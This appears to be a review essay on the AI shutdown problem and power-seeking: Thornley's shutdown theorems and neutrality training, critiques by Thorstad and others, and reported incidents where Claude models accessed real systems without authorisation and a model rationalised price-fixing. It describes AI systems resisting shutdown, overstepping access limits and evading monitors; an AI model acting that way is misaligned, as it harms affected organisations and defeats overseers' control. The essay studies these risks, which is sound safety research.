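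| Theorem | Conditions on the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available. They are transitive. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers better chances of what it prefers. Moving probability between options it is indifferent between makes no difference to it. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button. | If it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what follows a press, it reliably tries to cause one. |
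| Second | Its preferences don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive and complete. | If it has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. |
| Third | The conditions of the Second Theorem hold. It is indifferent between trajectories with the same achievements at each step and the same shutdown time. It will sometimes give up a little now for more later. | It will sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. |

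Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Under the Second Theorem's conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and by the First Theorem it may then interfere with the button.

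The Third Theorem covers agents that must give something up to interfere with their shutdown. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to gain three tomorrow, and would rather carry on tomorrow than shut down tonight. By transitivity, it prefers giving up today's fact and carrying on to keeping the fact and shutting down, so it will sacrifice something to stay on.

Developers could try to avoid this problem by training agents to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley argues that "manipulation" is a complicated idea and that developers couldn't be confident that an agent had learned a broad and strong enough dislike of it, so he gives up completeness instead.

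### No preference about when to shut down

Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). In the facts example, a POST agent prefers five facts to four when both lives are equally long, but has no preference in any of the 36 pairs where the lengths differ. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

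Thornley argues that real actions rarely fix how long an agent will run. They change the odds, and a competent POST agent won't give anything up to change them, because it has no preference between shorter and longer runs. If resisting shutdown always means giving something up, the agent won't resist, even though its random choices might suggest it would do so half the time. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, so the proposal makes only one change to the standard model.

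*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine assists a person. Non-Archimedean utilities allow some things to matter infinitely more than others. They therefore violate continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no exploitation argument.

### Training agents to be neutral

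In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

They trained the agents with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DREST). The agent repeats the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another. In run i, it gets this reward for a coin of value c:

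λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set at 0.9. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first four runs. On the fifth, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent can't keep track of the runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

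The team used two measures. USEFUL is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. NEUTRAL measures how random its choice of length is, using Shannon entropy. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. After 131,072 runs, DREST agents scored 0.9945 on NEUTRAL and 0.900 on USEFUL, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 and 0.936. When one length offered a coin worth ten times the other's, and the reward no longer corrected for the difference, NEUTRAL still stayed above 0.5. That is a loose standard, because it can mean a split as uneven as 89 to 11.

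In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks and tested them on grids that weren't used in training. DREST agents scored 11 or 18 percent higher on USEFUL than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The team suspects that random choice helped prevent the agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

A later write-up of the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each on 2,048 written problems offering a good and a bad option of each length. They then gave the models a different kind of problem, in which accepting a lower score for every possible length would make a longer run more likely.

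| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUTRAL | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| USEFUL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The lower half of the table matters most because the models were trained only on choices with certain outcomes. The training carried over, but only partly. An agent with a 0.2 or 0.3 probability of accepting a lower score to influence its shutdown is far from one that never does. Llama also generalised too broadly and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. The researchers measured the probabilities that the models gave to labelled answers, which is a much easier test than watching an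 agent with real opportunities to resist.

### Objections to the theorems and the training

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks an agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI agent might prefer to keep running until a person asks it to stop, and then take the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. If it cares about human wishes, it also won't be indifferent to whether it has defied them, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

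Thornley and colleagues had already considered agents that treat a shutdown request as evidence about their goal. They reply that such an agent would need the goal of serving its user, and giving it that goal seems to require solving the alignment problem. Thorstad thinks much less would be enough, since an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. He seems right that the theorem doesn't rule this out. But POST is meant as a backup for cases where the agent has learned the wrong goals, and its concern for human wishes is least certain in those cases.

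Thorstad also says that POST training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent learns to take the long run. A neutral agent takes it only half the time and averages 50.5 coins. As the long run offers more coins, the average loss grows without limit, although with only two run lengths it stays below half of the coins available.

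The gains of 11 and 18 percent don't settle this, because USEFUL compares an agent only with others whose runs are the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges the gap and leaves tests of overall performance to future work. The tax might be smaller outside the grids, where agents would mostly choose between actions that leave every run length possible. Thornley argues that a neutral agent could still do useful work under those conditions.

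It is also unclear whether developers could instil POST more reliably than good goals. The team is optimistic because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward correctly, whereas human preferences are complicated. They haven't yet run experiments comparing training for POST with training for good goals.

Even a perfectly neutral agent might build other agents that resist shutdown. In a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. But he says that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown won't sacrifice anything to hide what it is building, so people would probably notice in time to stop it.

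## Thorstad, Bales and their critics on whether AI will seek power

Thornley's proposal is a safeguard against AI systems that would otherwise resist shutdown. The usual reason for expecting them to resist, and to seek power more generally, is instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides this idea into three claims of rising strength:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
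- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as following from Goal Realization. Thorstad answers that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also argues that Goal Pursuit doesn't by itself imply catastrophe, since most people want a salary and very few want to rule the world.

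An argument for catastrophe therefore must establish something like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power on that scale, not a wide range of them. But if such agents were rare among possible agents, he would have to explain why developers would end up building one.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. For every step it has to wait, a reward is worth only γ times as much to it, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it always chose optimally. The power of being in s is

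Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power should concern only the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward for a single state. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will pick the best one, so its power is 3/4. Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve whatever goal one turns out to have, and it needn't involve control over anybody.

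The theorems don't depend on those particular odds. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards between the states in every possible way. They count an option as better for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. If there are four outcomes, including shutdown, and each has a different value, the values can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so an agent that could choose freely among the other three outcomes would do better to stay on in the remaining 18. With ten outcomes, staying on would be better in nine cases out of ten.

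More generally, if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a copy of those open after another, the choice with more futures is optimal for most reward functions. This holds only when no third choice leads to the same states, which excludes many situations where the agent can go back and choose again. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as the present will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

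Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. They require only that its decision-making be retargetable, meaning that someone can direct it at different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. They may not, because a system can learn to score well on a reward without making the reward its goal.

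An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region whenever this helps it elsewhere. If it cares up to some limit, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, which he does because he cares little for them. The model gives no reason to expect that designers would build an agent that cares so little about the region where people live. An agent that cared a great deal about that region would move resources there instead.

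### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He argues that it fails to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and the 2024 paper gives five reasons.

He calls the first problem premise shifting, because the theorems support claims other than the one at issue. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to keep their options open, but an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The result would be more threatening if removing people were the only way to avoid shutdown, but that condition would need a separate argument.

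Three other challenges concern what the models leave out. The "wise fool" problem is that they assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but represent its thinking with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thought. "Designer neutrality" means that the models assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, so they can't be used to predict what will happen when those people use some judgement. "Amorality" means that the agents lack moral understanding or motivation. Defenders could reply that the theorems are meant to describe the default, before anyone has succeeded in giving a system good goals. That is a reasonable use for them, but any estimate of how likely failure is then rests on Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment.

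The remaining challenge, threat durability, is that a serious threat must be hard for engineers to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions.

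Defenders could accept this result, but then they would have an easy way to make AI safe. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. But then their argument would depend on what agents care about, and they could no longer just count reward functions.

This seems to be Thorstad's best argument, because it shows how much the result depends on the way a modeller divides up the possibilities. Splitting shutdown into three kinds of harmless dream turns the example's four outcomes into six, and staying on is then best in only half of the assignments. A defender might say that the world offers more variety than a box of dreams. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the world and what agents would value in it, which the theorem doesn't establish.

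In June 2026, Thorstad revised the paper and retitled it *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The new version (Thorstad 2026) drops the resource model and keeps three challenges. Two are premise shifting and threat durability. The third, "motivational inertness", recasts most of what he said about designers and morality. It holds that we can learn little about what an agent will do from how it would behave if someone shuffled its values.

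His example, which also appeared in 2024, is a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If no two outcomes have the same value, 18 of the 24 possible orderings rank a crime highest, just as 18 favoured staying on. Nobody would conclude from this that the person is likely to commit a crime. To make the count relevant, defenders would have to show that training could easily have given an AI system one of the other sets of values, but the theorem doesn't model training.

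### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an AI system's desires are random and works out what follows. He wrote the paper during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, not at the Global Priorities Institute. He separates the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal was to bring you milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

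Gallow proves that in a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more actions, some are more likely to be chosen than others. If the strengths of an agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the chances of it choosing the three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also finds biases towards preserving the agent's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Improving its own mind might even leave more to chance, because the agent wouldn't know what it would choose afterwards.

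Gallow differs from Turner and colleagues partly because he lets the agent have desires about its own actions as well as their results. An agent that loves calculating digits of π, for example, may not want to stop calculating in order to disempower humanity. But he agrees with them that agents have some tendency to favor choices that leave them more options later.

Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Their paper grew out of a project involving the Global Priorities Institute, and they were in a reading group that Bales led.

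In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, which Bales and Thornley question, and that we know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

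Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first makes available everything the second does and something more. If the first option widens the range of what is available in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. He thinks survival, information and general-purpose resources such as money roughly fit this pattern.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney also proves that no ranking of options by power can predict random agents' choices in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and gives the other three equal chances. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. We can't predict which option the agent will choose without knowing its preferences. If it hates one outcome and likes the others equally,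 it will rule out the bad one, because it then gets a good outcome for certain, while the other option gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. If it likes only one outcome, it will raise that outcome's chance, since 1/2 is better than 1/3.

This limit matters less when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be well placed to get what it wanted, whatever that was. Most expected utility maximisers would therefore find such power tempting, unless pursuing it had serious drawbacks or their prospects were already very good. Where many powerful actors hold each other in check, convergence may not help much in predicting what agents will do. The dispute over the singularity matters here too, because a singularity is one way an AI system might get the chance to gain near-absolute power.

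Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment will be hard. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he expects one agent's power to reduce the others' at least to some extent.

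### From AI power to human disempowerment

Bales takes up that last question in "AI takeover and human disempowerment". He assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would lose theirs. Inferring that they must would confuse power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, with power-to, the ability to get things done. Instrumental convergence is about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone losing it, as when a researcher gets rich by curing a disease.

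He distinguishes three ways in which people could nevertheless lose power:

| Form of disempowerment | What it means | Through control over people | Through abilities and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems exercise illegitimate control over people | They force people to work for them or to stop threatening them | They use their abilities to gain this control |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build flourishing lives | They extract as much work as possible and suppress even minor interference | They take resources that people need |
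| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation | They direct civilisation towards their own goals | They control most resources, even if people keep enough to live well on Earth |

Control over people leads to domination most clearly if force works better than trade. Nations often do better by trading than by fighting, and AI systems might too, especially if people could retaliate with AI systems of their own. There also has to be what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that human labour and threats no longer matter to them. Taking resources doesn't depend on such a zone, since an AI system might want what people have even if the people themselves didn't matter to it.

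Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most plausible if AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. Making as much money as possible, forever, is such a goal, while giving good advice on a single share trade in the next minute is not. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals.

He ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AI systems will have them, some of those goals will be broad, people won't control the goals well enough to protect human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems reason to seek power. Three more are that these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, that they will outnumber people, and that people will hand them substantial power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force will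 work better than cooperation, and that AI systems will gain abilities in ways that deprive others of theirs.

Not all of these have to be true for disempowerment to happen. Bales says the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

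### Moral understanding and recent behaviour

A new section in Thorstad's 2026 version addresses the argument that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that these will seek catastrophic amounts of power. He accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that it can be harmless, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To pose the danger described, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowerment.

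Thorstad thinks the usual examples don't show that this is likely. In one, which resembles the shield-collecting failure, a system collected keys instead of opening chests with them, but the system was very simple. In another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then put this plan to it. It rejected the plan and said that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

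This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model that called price-fixing unethical and then, in a simulated business, found reasons to do it.

The incidents support the same conclusion. During cybersecurity exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had used biased reasoning to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

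The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model therefore seems to have been capable of better judgement than it showed during the task. Making the evidence clearer didn't change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

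Thorstad asks for reasons to think that models with moral understanding will fail to act on it, and these findings provide some. On a small scale, the models gave too much weight to a goal and too little to harm. The same bias can make such failures harder to detect. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when the system could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't.

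The incidents don't show that AI systems seek power for themselves. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between models or attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. The models gained access to systems as a means to an end, which fits a weak version of Goal Pursuit. But their task in the exercises was to break into something, so this reveals little about what they would do by default. In Bales's terms, their goals were narrow, and nothing they did comes close to supporting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

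The configuration error can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Some evidence also supports Thorstad's view that engineers can fix such problems. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Extra training on when to accept failure also reduced biased reasoning. But Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was, and the company couldn't find a single root cause.

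The company had also made a version of Mythos 5 with some of this extra training, and chose to release the version without it. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake. Carlsmith's premise about alignment rests on this kind of pressure, where a less safe system is more attractive to deploy.
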